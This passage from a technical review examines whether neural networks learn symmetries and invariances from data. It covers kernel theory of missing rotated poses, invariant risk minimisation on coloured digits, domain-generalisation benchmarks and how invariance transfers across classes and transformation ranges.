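Adding poses turns a wrong answer into an almost perfect one when the circles are apart, but makes the answer worse when they coincide. In that case, the points closest to the gap always belong to the other class, and each added pose brings them closer.

In both tables, the model succeeds by interpolating from neighbours. A dense orbit includes pictures of the same digit at nearly the same angle, and separation keeps pictures of the other digit at a distance. The calculation does not represent the fact that B kept its label when it was turned. In the four-point example with a = 0.6, training on A's remaining pose and only one pose of B gives a prediction of −0.75 for the missing picture. Adding B's other pose shows that turning B does not change its label, but the prediction moves further from the correct value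 of +1, to −2.02, because the extra picture enters the calculation only as one more nearby point with the wrong label.

As Perin and Deny increased the number of angles, the accuracy of a trained fully connected network rose gradually, much as the formula predicted. If the network had learned the symmetry itself, we might instead expect its accuracy to jump once it had been trained on enough examples.

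Extending the theory from circles to handwritten digits requires some rough approximations. The poses of two real digits do not alternate evenly, so Perin and Deny average K along its diagonals to make it circulant, which they admit has no prior justification. The predicted error still tracked the exact kernel error across pairs of digits, for fully connected networks with one hidden layer and with five. It also qualitatively matched the error of an ordinary finite-width network. With 13 examples of each digit instead of one, the formula still predicted which datasets would be harder but no longer predicted the size of the errors accurately.

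For the fully connected networks, the two quantities in the formula are related to pixel distances. λ_N grew roughly in proportion to the distance between the average images of the two orbits, and ⟨λ⁻¹⟩ in proportion to the inverse of an orbit's radius, which is the distance from each pose to the average of all of them. The orbit of a perfectly round 0 has a radius of zero, since turning the digit changes nothing. Most digits change a lot when they turn, and a turned digit can be closer in pixels to a different digit than to its own upright version. A general bias towards smooth or simple functions does not help, because a smooth function gives similar answers for nearby images, and the poses of one digit are not near each other.

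### When the architecture already has the symmetry

The same formula explains why some convolutional networks fill the gap perfectly and others do not. If a fully connected layer takes the responses of a convolutional layer as input, it can weight each position differently, so the output still depends on where the digit is. Perin and Deny prove, for a network with one convolutional layer, that the similarities between all horizontal shifts of a picture are circulant but in general not constant. The spectral error therefore applies as before, and in their tests this network did not generalise well to a missing shift, even though its filters were equivariant to shifts.

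*Global average pooling* replaces each filter's responses with their average over all positions. All shifted copies of a picture are then equally similar to any other picture, which corresponds to b = 1 in the four-point example. As b approaches 1, the eigenvalue λ₁ = 1 − b goes to zero, its inverse grows without limit, and the error shrinks to zero, as long as the two classes can be told apart (a below 1). For this kernel, the missing pose is identical to the poses in the training set. In the tests, the error was zero to numerical precision.

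The pooled network has no such guarantee for rotations, but its errors on rotated digits were very low, and the spectral formula described them less well than those of the other networks. Perin and Deny cannot fully explain this, but they suspect that the network uses similarities in the local structure of rotated copies. When they changed the filters to remove the overlap between them, the network failed on some pairs of digits.

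### Networks that learn features

Perin and Deny conclude that conventional networks have no mechanism for learning a symmetry that their architecture lacks. Their proofs assume a fixed kernel, while a real network's kernel changes as it learns features. The networks in their experiments could learn features and still failed, which is some evidence for the broader conclusion. But those networks were small and were trained on digits. Perin and Deny acknowledge that networks might learn symmetries with other datasets, other starting weights or more feature learning.

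Feature learning makes a large difference on at least one task, modular addition, in which a model receives two numbers a and b between 0 and p − 1 and must return the remainder when a + b is divided by p. The answer stays the same if we swap the numbers, or add k to one and subtract k from the other. Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) prove in *Why Do You Grok?* that kernel methods that treat the p numbers as interchangeable symbols cannot do well unless they train on at least a fixed fraction of all p² pairs. But a network that fits its training data with suitably small weights needs only about p^(5/3) pairs, which is a smaller fraction of the total as p grows. In their experiments, the network's tangent kernel hardly changed while the network was memorising the training pairs, then changed drastically afterwards. This fits their explanation that grokking begins when the network leaves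 the fixed-kernel regime.

*Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* (Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin, 2026) examines what an adaptable kernel learns on the same task. The method alternates between fitting a kernel regression and reweighting the inputs towards the directions in which the fitted function changes most. Trained on a random half of the pairs with p = 61, it reached 100% accuracy on the other half, and the learned weights had the structure of the task's symmetry group. Interpolation between neighbours cannot explain this, because the input marks a in one list and b in another, so (3, 5) and (5, 3) have no marked entry in common.

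However, the symmetry that the method learned depended on which pairs were missing. When Tomàs and colleagues left out only the 61 doubles, such as (7, 7), accuracy on the doubles was 0%. Swapping the two numbers maps this training set onto itself, and the learned features encoded the swap and little else. Swapping leaves a double unchanged, so it could not link a double to any pair in the training set. With a Gaussian kernel, removing one more pair, chosen at random, raised accuracy on the doubles to 98%. Removing pairs together with their swapped partners left accuracy near zero, however many they removed. With a quadratic kernel, it took 100 random removals to reach 62%.

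They then fixed the starting features to encode only the swap, and trained on a random half of the pairs for p = 29. The model answered an unseen pair correctly exactly when its swapped partner was in the training set. The learned symmetry therefore filled part of the gap, which the fixed-kernel theory rules out, but only the part that swapping connects to the training data. The pattern of the missing data can therefore matter more than the amount. Gaps in real collections usually have a pattern, as when nearly all images of upside-down dogs are missing.

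Modular addition is also an unusually favourable case, because any two pairs with the same answer are connected by one of the task's symmetries. Learning the symmetries therefore amounts to learning the task. In digit classification, by contrast, no rotation turns one person's 4 into another's, and a network can learn to classify 4s well without representing rotation.

### Newer architectures and added mechanisms

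More recent evidence on standard networks is mixed. *Loss Landscape Geometry of Partial Differential Equation Emulators* (2026) examined networks trained to predict fluid flow. They had low error on ordinary test data and became approximately equivariant to shifts, but not to the rotations and reflections of a square. The paper traces the difference to how a training step on one example affects the model's output on transformed versions of it. For rotations and reflections, the improvement did not carry over consistently to the rest of the orbit. The tangent kernel measures the same kind of carry-over, so this explanation extends Perin and Deny's idea to networks whose kernel is not fixed. However, *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that small transformers extended rotation, translation and scale invariance beyond the trained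 range. The claim that conventional networks have no mechanism for doing this is therefore too strong in general.

Another response is to add a mechanism but let the network learn the particular symmetry. Dinh and Deny (2026), in *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition*, trained networks on digits rotated by up to 72 degrees in either direction, in 36-degree steps. A plain network's accuracy dropped sharply at larger angles. Their alternative learns a matrix that changes the network's internal representation the way a 36-degree rotation changes the image. Applying the matrix repeatedly reproduces the effect of rotations that were not in the training data. At test time, the system tries every number of repetitions and keeps the one that brings the representation closest to stored examples in a standard pose. This system's accuracy stayed nearly constant over the full circle.

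This method needs some prior knowledge, though less than an architecture with rotation built in. During training, the developers gave the system the number of steps each picture had been turned, and they added a penalty that pushes the matrix to return to its starting point after a set number of repetitions. They therefore specified that the transformation repeats and eventually cycles, and the system learned which transformation it was. Dinh and Deny have shown this only for simple digit pictures. They do not know how far beyond the training range such an operator can be relied on, or where in a deeper network it should go.

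### Broad pretraining

Perin and Deny trained their networks from random starting weights, whereas many current vision systems start from models pretrained on huge image collections. Pretraining could help in two ways. The pretraining images might already include the poses missing from the later training data, so there would be no gap to fill. Or pretraining might produce features in which rotated copies of an object are close together and different objects are far apart, so interpolation would succeed, as the spectral formula predicts.

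Pretrained models do contain useful information about orientation. *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (2025) used them to turn images upright before classification. This required no further training, and accuracy on randomly rotated images was 0.4 to 2.1 percentage points higher than with methods trained for the particular dataset.

But a model may contain information about how far an image has been rotated and still not use it. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) tested pretrained image encoders on handwritten characters from Omniglot, a collection of many alphabets. A simple linear classifier could tell from the encoders' features how far a character had been rotated, with accuracy well above the 11% expected by chance. Yet Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model built on one of these encoders, scored 50.7% on the rotated characters. The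 developers of the upright-turning method had decided in advance that orientation should not matter and wrote a procedure to remove it, whereas nothing in the vision-language model's training had forced it to do the same.

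## Theory of misleading cues: what several training environments can identify

Developers can name a rotation in advance, but many unwanted dependences are on something nobody thought to name. A *spurious feature* is one that accompanies the label in the training data but need not do so elsewhere. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, give the example of photographs in which most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts. A network can do well on these by labelling green landscapes as cows, and it then fails on a cow at the beach. (A filter for harmful prompts can come to rely on their format in much the same way.)

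More photographs of the same kind don't help, so Arjovsky and colleagues use data gathered under several known conditions, called *environments*, such as different countries or hospitals. If 80% of the cows in one country's pictures stand on grass and 90% in another's, the link between cows and grass evidently varies.

### The coloured digits

Their test case is a set of handwritten digits. Digits 0 to 4 are labelled 0 and digits 5 to 9 are labelled 1, then a random quarter of the labels are flipped, so shape predicts the label at most 75% of the time. Each digit is also coloured red or green, and the colour matches the label 90% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

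Ordinary training, or *empirical risk minimisation*, pools the data and minimises the average error. In an equal mixture of the two training environments, colour is right 85% of the time. Adding shape cannot improve on this, because the two cues disagree on 32.5% of the digits and colour is right on about two thirds of those. The most accurate rule in training is therefore to always follow colour, which gives 10% accuracy in the test environment. The network that Arjovsky and colleagues trained this way scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% in the test.

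The evidence against colour appears only when we treat the environments separately. The table shows the probability that the label is 1, given the cues a model uses.

| What the model uses | Colour right 90% of the time | Colour right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Shape alone, indicating 1 | 75% | 75% |
| Colour alone, indicating 1 | 90% | 80% |
| Both, each indicating 1 | 96% | 92% |
| Both, shape indicating 1 and colour 0 | 25% | 43% |

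Only the row for shape alone is the same in both columns. A model that uses colour would need to give different probabilities in the two environments to do its best in each. If colour were right 90% of the time in both, the columns would be identical and every row would look equally stable, however many digits each environment contained.

### One predictor for every environment

*Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) turns this comparison into a training objective. It looks for features of the input on which one and the same predictor is the best possible in every training environment. If Φ computes the features, w is the predictor that uses them and Rᵉ is the error in environment e, the problem is to

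minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ), subject to w being optimal for Φ in every environment e.

Features that carry no information also satisfy the constraint, since the best constant guess can be the same in every environment. The method keeps shape because it minimises the error.

The exact problem is hard to solve, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty. They multiply the model's score by a number w, fixed at 1, and measure how quickly the error in each environment would change if w moved. The training loss becomes

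Σₑ [Rᵉ(Φ) + λ(dRᵉ/dw)²], with the derivative taken at w = 1.

Suppose a model uses colour alone and is 85% confident, the best value for the pooled data. Its score, the log-odds, is ln(0.85/0.15), or about 1.73. The ideal score is 2.20 in the first environment, where colour is right 90% of the time, and 1.39 in the second, where it is right 80% of the time. Increasing w therefore lowers the loss in the first environment and raises it in the second. The slopes are −0.087 and +0.087, and each adds 0.0075λ to the loss. For a model that uses shape, the ideal score is 1.10 in both environments and the penalty is zero.

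The shape model's prediction error is still higher, by about 0.14 per environment on logarithmic loss. It beats this colour model only if λ is above roughly 19. With environments at 86% and 84%, λ would have to exceed about 460. If the environments did not differ, no value of λ would be large enough.

In the experiment, IRM scored 70.8% in training and 66.9% in the test environment. A network given the digits in grey scored 73.0% in the test. A developer who removes or randomises colour has to know already that colour is the problem. IRM doesn't require that knowledge, but it does require knowing which environment each example came from.

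### How many environments it takes

A coloured digit has just one unstable feature. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses a model with several, each associated with the label more strongly in some environments than in others. The analysis assumes unlimited data from each environment, so any failure is due to the objective itself. When the input is a linear mixture of the features, IRM recovers the right predictor only if there are more environments than unstable features, except in degenerate cases.

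For example, suppose two unstable features, ink colour and border thickness, are equally noisy. Their associations with the label have strengths 2 and 1 in one environment, and 1 and 2 in another. Each feature alone looks unstable, but their sum has strength 3 in both environments, so it passes the test. A model that uses the sum as well as shape also has a lower training error than one that uses shape alone, so IRM selects it. In a new environment where both associations are reversed, the sum is associated with the wrong label. A third training environment with strengths 2 and 2 would rule out the sum, because its strength there is 4, and no other combination of the two features has the same strength in all three.

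Photographs and text may have thousands of unstable features, but few datasets have that many environments. Arjovsky and colleagues had also proved a guarantee for the linear case that requires many environments, though two were often enough in their experiments.

For non-linear models, more environments may not help unless they roughly cover the range of conditions the model will meet. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove this by constructing a predictor that uses only the stable features on inputs typical of the training environments, and all the features everywhere else. When there are many unstable features, almost every training example falls in the typical region, so the IRM penalty is exponentially small. But in an environment moderately far from those in training, the predictor behaves almost exactly like an ordinarily trained one, and if the associations are reversed strongly enough, it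 gets nearly everything wrong. This is the same underdetermination as in the previous section, with environments in place of poses. The proof shows that the IRM objective barely penalizes such a predictor, but not that training would find it. Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that if the training environments did cover the range, ordinary training could be expected to work too.

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) found that the practical penalty also failed on variants of the coloured digits, most clearly when colour was the stable feature and shape the unstable one. Finding the stable features can be computationally hard even when the data are sufficient to identify them. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025) proves that, with two environments, deciding whether any non-trivial linear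 invariant predictor exists is NP-hard, so no efficient method works in every case unless P = NP.

### Why pooled data are not enough

Most datasets carry no environment labels, and several methods try to infer them. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that this is impossible without further assumptions. Their counterexample gives the coloured digits a second possible history:

- Shape is right 75% of the time everywhere, and colour is right 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other.
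- Colour is right 85% of the time everywhere, and shape is right 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other.

The two histories produce exactly the same data when their environments are mixed in equal parts. Colour and shape are both right on 63.75% of the digits, only colour is right on 21.25%, only shape on 11.25%, and neither on 3.75%. A method given only the mixture must treat the two histories alike, although it should keep shape in one and colour in the other. Lin and colleagues prove that such an alternative history exists for essentially any pooled dataset of this kind.

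They also tested this on real digit images. When shape was stable, the method from *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020) scored 67.2% in the test environment, about as well as IRM with the true environment labels. When colour was stable, it scored 17.8%, against 84.7% for IRM. The method starts from an ordinarily trained model and looks for the division of the data across which that model's predictions are least stable. This works best if the model relies entirely on the spurious feature. In effect, the method assumes that whatever ordinary training learns most readily should be discarded. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) describes the same ambiguity for graph data, where two inference methods did worse than ordinary training.

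Easily obtained side information can resolve the ambiguity. Lin and colleagues learn the environments from variables such as the date of a record or the location of a satellite image, and prove conditions under which this identifies the stable features. Many datasets have lost such information by the time anyone trains on them. Arjovsky and colleagues note that the compilers of MNIST deliberately shuffled digits from different groups of writers, which made the training and test sets more alike but discarded the evidence of what stays stable across writers.

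### Benchmarks for new environments

*Domain generalisation* is the task of training on several environments and predicting well in an unseen one. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ordinary training with eight specialised methods on seven image collections. The study trained 45,900 networks and gave every method the same network architectures, data augmentation and number of tuning attempts. No method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average. With settings chosen on data from the training environments, average accuracy was 67.0% for ordinary training, 67.2% for the best specialised method and 66.0% for IRM.

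Tuning mattered most for the coloured digits. IRM scored 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0%, averaged over hiding each of the three environments in turn. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the settings on data from the hidden environment, the scores were 70.2% and 58.5%. IRM could evidently reduce the reliance on colour, but only with suitable settings, and tuning on validation data where colour still predicts the label will select the wrong ones. In the other six collections, the environments change how the pictures look, for example from photographs to cartoons, but probably not which label a given picture should have, so there may be little for IRM to correct.

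The overall pattern has lasted. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) still describes ordinary training as hard to beat, citing results on WILDS, a collection of naturally occurring shifts, and on training spread across many devices. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks on combinations of video, sound, text and sensor readings. They call the gains from specialised methods marginal. That description fits sentiment analysis, where the best method scored 66.6% and ordinary training 65.6%, but not the diagnosis of motor faults, where the scores were 78.2% and 69.9%. No method was consistently best. One of the strongest on videos of kitchen tasks came last on the motors, below ordinary training. Networks trained directly on the target environment reached 99.9% on the motors, so much of the problem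 remains unsolved.

Large pretrained models complicate these comparisons, because their pretraining data may already include pictures like those in the "unseen" environment. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) criticised the standard definition of the task for not addressing pretrained weights. According to *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026), Mayilvahanan and colleagues showed in 2025 that the apparent success of large models on these tasks often comes from this overlap in the data.

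IRM does much better when the environments differ in the spurious feature itself. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) built pairs of text environments in which a misleading cue varied in strength, then reversed the cue in the test. IRM beat ordinary training in all nine combinations of dataset and type of cue, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. It lost 2.2 to 11.7 points on data like the training data, where the cue was still useful. On real biographies, models had to tell two professions apart. Gender matched the stereotype for 99% of people in one training environment and 80% in the other. When the test reversed this association, accuracy averaged 43% for ordinary training and 79% for IRM.

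These experiments trained only a linear layer on top of a fixed language model, so they do not show that IRM would work as well when the whole model is trained. The researchers also designed the environments with the cue in mind. Grunenwald and colleagues report that in earlier tests on language inference, IRM helped little when the environments were natural genres of text, and more when researchers built them to differ in a known bias.

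### What to collect

The size of the difference between environments also determines how much data a method needs. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, study a linear model with d dimensions of input, k of them stable, and E environments. They write γ for how far the unstable features' behaviour differs between environments. If every unstable direction varies enough, the number of examples needed from each environment is proportional to

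k(d − k)/(Eγ²).

Doubling γ therefore saves as much data as quadrupling the number of environments. When γ = 0, no amount of data can identify the stable features.

Sufficiently different data can even make a special objective unnecessary. Suppose the coloured digits gain a third environment of equal size. If colour is right 70% of the time there, it is right 80% of the time overall, and ordinary training still favours it over shape. If colour is right only 20% of the time there, its overall accuracy drops to 63%, below that of shape. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) tested both versions with standard methods. Accuracy in the worst environment was far below that in the others when the 70% environment was added, but the gap nearly closed when the 20% environment was added instead.

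The reversed environment also doesn't have to be large. If colour is right 85% of the time in the original data and 10% in the new data, shape becomes the better guide once the new data make up a little over 13% of the total. The model's confidence would still vary with colour, so it would not be exactly invariant, but the label it rates most likely would follow shape.

Zhou and colleagues found a similar effect in Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which the type of bird usually matches the background. When bird and background were strongly linked, accuracy on the worst-performing combination was 68% with ordinary training and 79% with a method that concentrates on that group. After they removed the link from the training data, the figures rose to 84% and 87%.

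## Controlled experiments on transfer to new objects, classes and ranges

Perin and Deny's theory implies that a network will seldom carry an invariance from classes shown under every transformation to a class shown under only some, but their proofs assume a fixed kernel and their experiments used small networks on digits. Other researchers have tested larger networks, controlling which transformations of each object appear in training. Their results seem to conflict. Some networks recognise transformed versions of objects from classes they never saw in training, while others fail to share an invariance between two classes in the same dataset.

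### From common classes to rare ones

Most real datasets have many examples of a few classes and few examples of the rest. If rotation affects every class in the same way, a network could in principle learn from the common classes to ignore it in the rare ones. Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, tested this with Kuzushiji-49, a dataset of handwritten Japanese characters in 49 classes. They cut the training data to 7,864 images, with 4,828 in the largest class and five in the smallest. More than half of the classes had fewer than ten images. They rotated every image by a random angle. In two other versions of the dataset, they varied the background brightness or the thickness of the strokes instead.

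They measured invariance error separately for each class, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In all three versions, the error rose steadily as classes got smaller. A common remedy for unbalanced data is to draw from every class equally often later in training. This lowered the error somewhat, but the trend remained, probably because the remedy repeats the few images of a rare class without showing them in new orientations.

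A rare class has fewer characters and fewer orientations, and either shortage could explain its weaker invariance. To separate the two, Zhou and colleagues built datasets in which every class started from five original images, and larger classes differed only in having more transformed copies of those five. Invariance still depended on class size, so the rare classes mainly lacked varied transformations.

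A different kind of model can learn the missing information from the common classes. The same team trained an image generator to produce varied versions of a picture without telling it the picture's class, then used it to augment the rare classes. When the images varied in stroke thickness, accuracy averaged over classes rose from 39.5% to 49.2%, while augmenting with the true transformation gave 53.6%. On an unbalanced set of German traffic signs, where lighting and background vary naturally, accuracy rose from 64.5% to 75.2%. The method brought no improvement on iNaturalist, a collection of 8,142 species. The team did not try it on rotation because they knew of no generator of this type that had learned to rotate images.

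### To classes absent from training

Biscione and Bowers (2021), in *Learning Online Visual Invariances for Novel Objects via Supervised and Self-Supervised Training*, found much better transfer. They rendered three-dimensional models of objects from ten classes, such as buses, knives and tables, and trained seven standard convolutional networks to name the class. Each network trained on images with one kind of variation: shifts, rotations in the image plane, changes of scale, brightness or contrast, or changes of viewpoint, in which the camera moves around the object. They then tested the networks on ten other classes, including aeroplanes, chairs and guitars.

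The networks had no labels for the new classes, so Biscione and Bowers compared internal representations. They showed a network a transformed object and five candidates, one of which was the same object transformed differently. A trial counted as correct if that candidate's last-layer representation was the most similar to the first object's. Guessing would give 20%. The networks scored about 90% for every transformation except viewpoint, where they scored about 70%. On photographs of real objects, the viewpoint score fell to about 60%.

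Training on five objects per class, 50 in total, worked as well as training on thousands. But the training data had to include the particular transformation. Learning to ignore shifts did not help with rotation, scale or viewpoint, and invariance transferred only between brightness and contrast. In networks trained without any transformation, a car turned by 90 degrees could have nearly the same representation as a slightly turned horse.

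An eighth network learned, without class labels, to judge whether two pictures showed the same object. On new classes, it was right 95% to 99% of the time for most transformations and 83% of the time for viewpoint, compared with 50% for guessing. So the result does not depend on learning to name classes.

These scores do not guarantee that a classifier built on the same network will be invariant. To label the new classes, a developer would have to train the network further, and if the new pictures all show objects in one pose, this training can erase the invariance. Biscione and Bowers avoided the problem by not retraining.

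Speicher, Nanda and Gummadi (2024), in *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning*, measured how far such transfer extends. They pasted photographs of objects onto nature scenes and trained a separate network for each of 18 transformations, including rotation, blurring and inverted colours. Their sensitivity score is the average distance between the representations of two versions of the same image, divided by the average distance between the representations of any two images, so a lower score means more invariance.

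| Transformation used in training | Training objects | New objects | Random patterns | CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one tested | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| A different one | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| None | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.44 |

Switching to new objects of the same kind made almost no difference. On random patterns and ordinary photographs, most of the advantage over an untransformed training set disappeared, and the remaining gap was smaller than the spread of the individual scores. An earlier study of convolutional networks, *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018), similarly found that augmentation made the networks more invariant to shifts mainly on images shifted by the same procedure as in training. It found no sign that the networks had learned to ignore shifts in general.

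Invariance can also transfer when it is unwanted. Speicher and colleagues trained networks to classify CIFAR-10 photographs, then froze them and trained a new final layer to identify which of ten small objects had been pasted onto each picture. The new layer reached 56% accuracy when the network had never seen the pasted objects. When the objects had appeared in the original training images, at random and unrelated to the labels, accuracy was 15%, barely above chance. The network had failed at selectivity because it had learned to discard a feature that the later task needed.

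### New orientations of a partly shown object

Biscione and Bowers tested entirely new objects, whereas Perin and Deny studied objects that had appeared in training in only some poses. Cooper, Harari and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations*, studied this second case in three dimensions. They trained networks to tell apart 50 individual objects, such as 50 aeroplanes. Between 10 and 40 of the objects appeared in every orientation, and the others only within a narrow range. The total number of images stayed at 200,000, so any change in the results came from how the images were distributed.

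Accuracy on the unseen orientations rose with the number of fully shown objects, but mostly for in-plane rotations of familiar views, like turning a photograph on a table. The models also recognised objects turned slightly away from a familiar view, and some views with a familiar silhouette, such as an aeroplane seen from behind when training had shown only the front. A formula combining these three kinds of similarity predicted the pattern of success, with a correlation above 0.8 in every condition. Three convolutional networks and a vision transformer gave similar results. The pattern appeared even when the fully shown objects were aeroplanes and the partly shown ones were abstract figures made of blocks.

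An in-plane rotation only rearranges what is already in the picture, while turning an object in depth exposes surfaces that the training images never showed. A model can't infer those surfaces from a general rule about rotation, though it might infer them from knowledge of similar objects. This probably explains why viewpoint was the hardest case in Biscione and Bowers's experiments.

Cooper and colleagues looked for the source of the transfer in the second-to-last layer. Some units responded to the same object in both familiar and unfamiliar orientations, and the more consistent their responses, the higher the network's accuracy. Consistency for objects shown in only some orientations during training closely tracked consistency for objects shown in all of them. They hypothesize that the units detect features that both groups of objects share, so invariance learned from one group spreads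 to the other, but the evidence is correlational.

### Correct answers by separate routes

Moskalev and colleagues also plotted the last hidden layer of their augmented network, which relied on different parts of a digit in each orientation. The four orientations of one digit often lay far apart, though still inside the region for the correct class. The parts the network relied on varied less when digits were shifted than when they were rotated. After realignment, their similarity was 0.57 out of 1 for shifted digits and 0.17 for rotated ones.

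Kvinge and colleagues likewise concluded that augmented convolutional networks become invariant mainly in their final layers. They measured whether each filter's response map turns with the image, and found that training barely improved this. Their measure would miss a family of rotated detectors in which turning the image shifts the response from one detector to another, like the ones that Olah and colleagues found. *SEIS* also compares each filter only with itself, but it uses a looser test of equivariance, which is whether a linear map over positions can relate the responses for the original image to those for the transformed one. On this test, augmentation raised the equivariance score in the deeper layers of an image classifier from about 0.45 to 0.62.

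If a network has learned a separate rule for each orientation, the rules need not agree on unfamiliar images. This fits the rapid loss of invariance that Moskalev and colleagues saw as they blended digits into clothing. It also fits a finding by Lyle and colleagues that networks differing only in their random starting weights varied much more in their invariance on clothing than on the digits they were trained on. Training on digits had left the networks' behaviour on clothing partly dependent on those starting weights.

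The penalty on the logit error, which preserved invariance at some cost in accuracy, brought the similarity of the important regions up to 0.95. A linear model shows how the penalty can do damage. If the model multiplies its input by a matrix W, the penalty for a picture x and its turned copy gx is ½‖Wε‖², where ε = x − gx. Gradient descent on this penalty alone gives

W(t) = W(0) exp(−εεᵀt),

so the model gradually stops responding to differences in the direction ε and keeps its response to every other direction. One picture removes one direction. Thousands of pictures remove many, including some that help to tell a 4 from a 7. In the end a linear model can use only the average of the four orientations, which is a blurred version of the digit.

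A non-linear network could avoid this loss, and the proof guarantees only that the model's greatest sensitivity will not increase. In practice, the penalised networks did lose sensitivity, but their accuracy also fell, by about three points for shifts (from 96.2% to 93.1%) and about six points for rotations. On blended pictures, the penalised network held its accuracy better than the augmented one for shifts, but not for rotations. Moskalev and colleagues set the penalty high enough to reach a similarity of at least 0.95, so these figures reflect near-complete invariance. A weaker penalty might reduce accuracy less.

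### Larger turns, shifts and scalings

The remaining kind of gap is a limited range, where every class appears transformed but only by small amounts. Santos-Escriche and colleagues studied it with a very small transformer of about 51,000 weights. Its inputs were point clouds, which list the three-dimensional coordinates of points on an object's surface.

They first tested which symmetries the transformer could learn from a limited number of transformed copies, with no gap between training and test data. One dataset contained five shapes: a sphere, a ring, a double ring, two separate spheres and two linked rings. Stretching or shearing such a shape does not change which of the five it is, so a failure to learn these transformations cannot be due to ambiguous labels. The transformer needed few copies to learn shifts, rotations, reflections and uniform scaling. It did worse on shears and general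 linear maps, which alter angles, even with many copies. On ModelNet10, a collection of everyday objects in ten categories, it also had more trouble with combinations, such as a rotation together with a shift.

A model that is exactly invariant to rotations and to shifts is also invariant to both together, so the difficulty must come from learning them approximately. Santos-Escriche and colleagues suggest several causes. A rotation combined with a shift has six adjustable quantities instead of three, so the same number of copies covers the possibilities more thinly. The mechanisms for the two symmetries use the same parts of the network in different ways, and their small errors may add up. Giving the transformer more attention heads, which work in parallel, did not solve the problem.

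They then trained the transformer on small transformations of the ModelNet10 objects and tested it on larger ones. Rotations were below 90 degrees in training and between 90 and 180 degrees in testing. The objects were about 2 units wide, and shifts were at most 1.5 units in training and between 1.5 and 3 units in testing. Objects were enlarged at most 1.5 times in training and between 1.5 and 2 times in testing. The transformer remained approximately invariant to these larger transformations. Tests on small molecules gave similar results, except that performance was worse on larger shifts.

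The ModelNet10 objects start in roughly standard poses, and training only required the model to ignore small rotations from those poses. The resulting invariance need not extend to large rotations. It would extend if the model ignored small rotations of every input, including objects already turned by 80 degrees, because two 80-degree turns make a 160-degree turn.

### How attention can ignore a rotation

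The explanation that Santos-Escriche and colleagues propose lies in the way a transformer compares points. In each attention step, every point collects information from all the others, and a score decides how much weight each one gets. In simplified form, the score between points i and j is

xᵢᵀBxⱼ,

where xᵢ and xⱼ are their coordinates and B is a matrix that the model learns. If B is a multiple of the identity matrix, the score is proportional to the dot product of the two points, which depends only on their distances from the origin and the angle between them. A rotation changes none of these.

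The points (1, 0) and (1, 2) have a dot product of 1 × 1 + 0 × 2 = 1. A quarter-turn moves them to (0, 1) and (−2, 1), and their dot product is still 0 × (−2) + 1 × 1 = 1. If B counted only the first coordinate, the turn would change the score from 1 to 0. A rotation of any size preserves the dot product exactly, so once training on small rotations has pushed B towards the identity, the scores are stable for large rotations too.

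A point's scores can change when the object rotates, as long as the differences between them stay the same. This is because the softmax function converts each point's scores into weights that add up to one, and adding the same amount to all of those scores leaves the weights unchanged. In a transformer trained with 16 rotated copies of each object, the attention weights for new objects stayed almost the same as the objects turned.

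Stable weights alone do not make the answer invariant. The information that the model averages with those weights still rotates with the object, so other parts of the network have to remove that dependence. Santos-Escriche and colleagues also only observed the mechanism, and they leave to future work the test of altering it inside a full transformer to see whether invariance fails.

The model seems to handle shifts and scaling with other parts of the network. For shifts, many points attend to the same landmark point, and the model appears to subtract that point's position, leaving relative coordinates. For scaling, a standard step called layer normalisation divides out the overall size. The network has no similar ready-made mechanism for shears. For example, a shear that adds each point's second coordinate to its first turns the two example points into (1, 0) and (3, 2), raising their dot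 product from 1 to 3.

### Why some gaps are filled and others are not

Much of the apparent conflict between Zhou and colleagues and Biscione and Bowers comes from how they counted data. Fifty objects were enough for Biscione and Bowers because they transformed each object at random throughout training, so the network saw it in many positions. Zhou and colleagues gave each image one fixed transformation, so a class of five images had only five orientations. In a control experiment, they also found, like Biscione and Bowers, that more transformations of the same few originals can produce invariance. Both studies suggest that developers with a limited budget should collect more variation per class before more objects.

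The tasks also differed. A network that had seen five images of a rare character had to choose among 49 labels, most of which it had learned from a different number of images. In the five-way choice, the network only had to find the same object among four others picked at random, often from different classes. This requires only modest invariance. Zhou and colleagues did not run a similar comparison on the internal representations of their rare classes, so their networks may have had more transferable features than the predictions revealed. They leave open why the predictions did not benefit.

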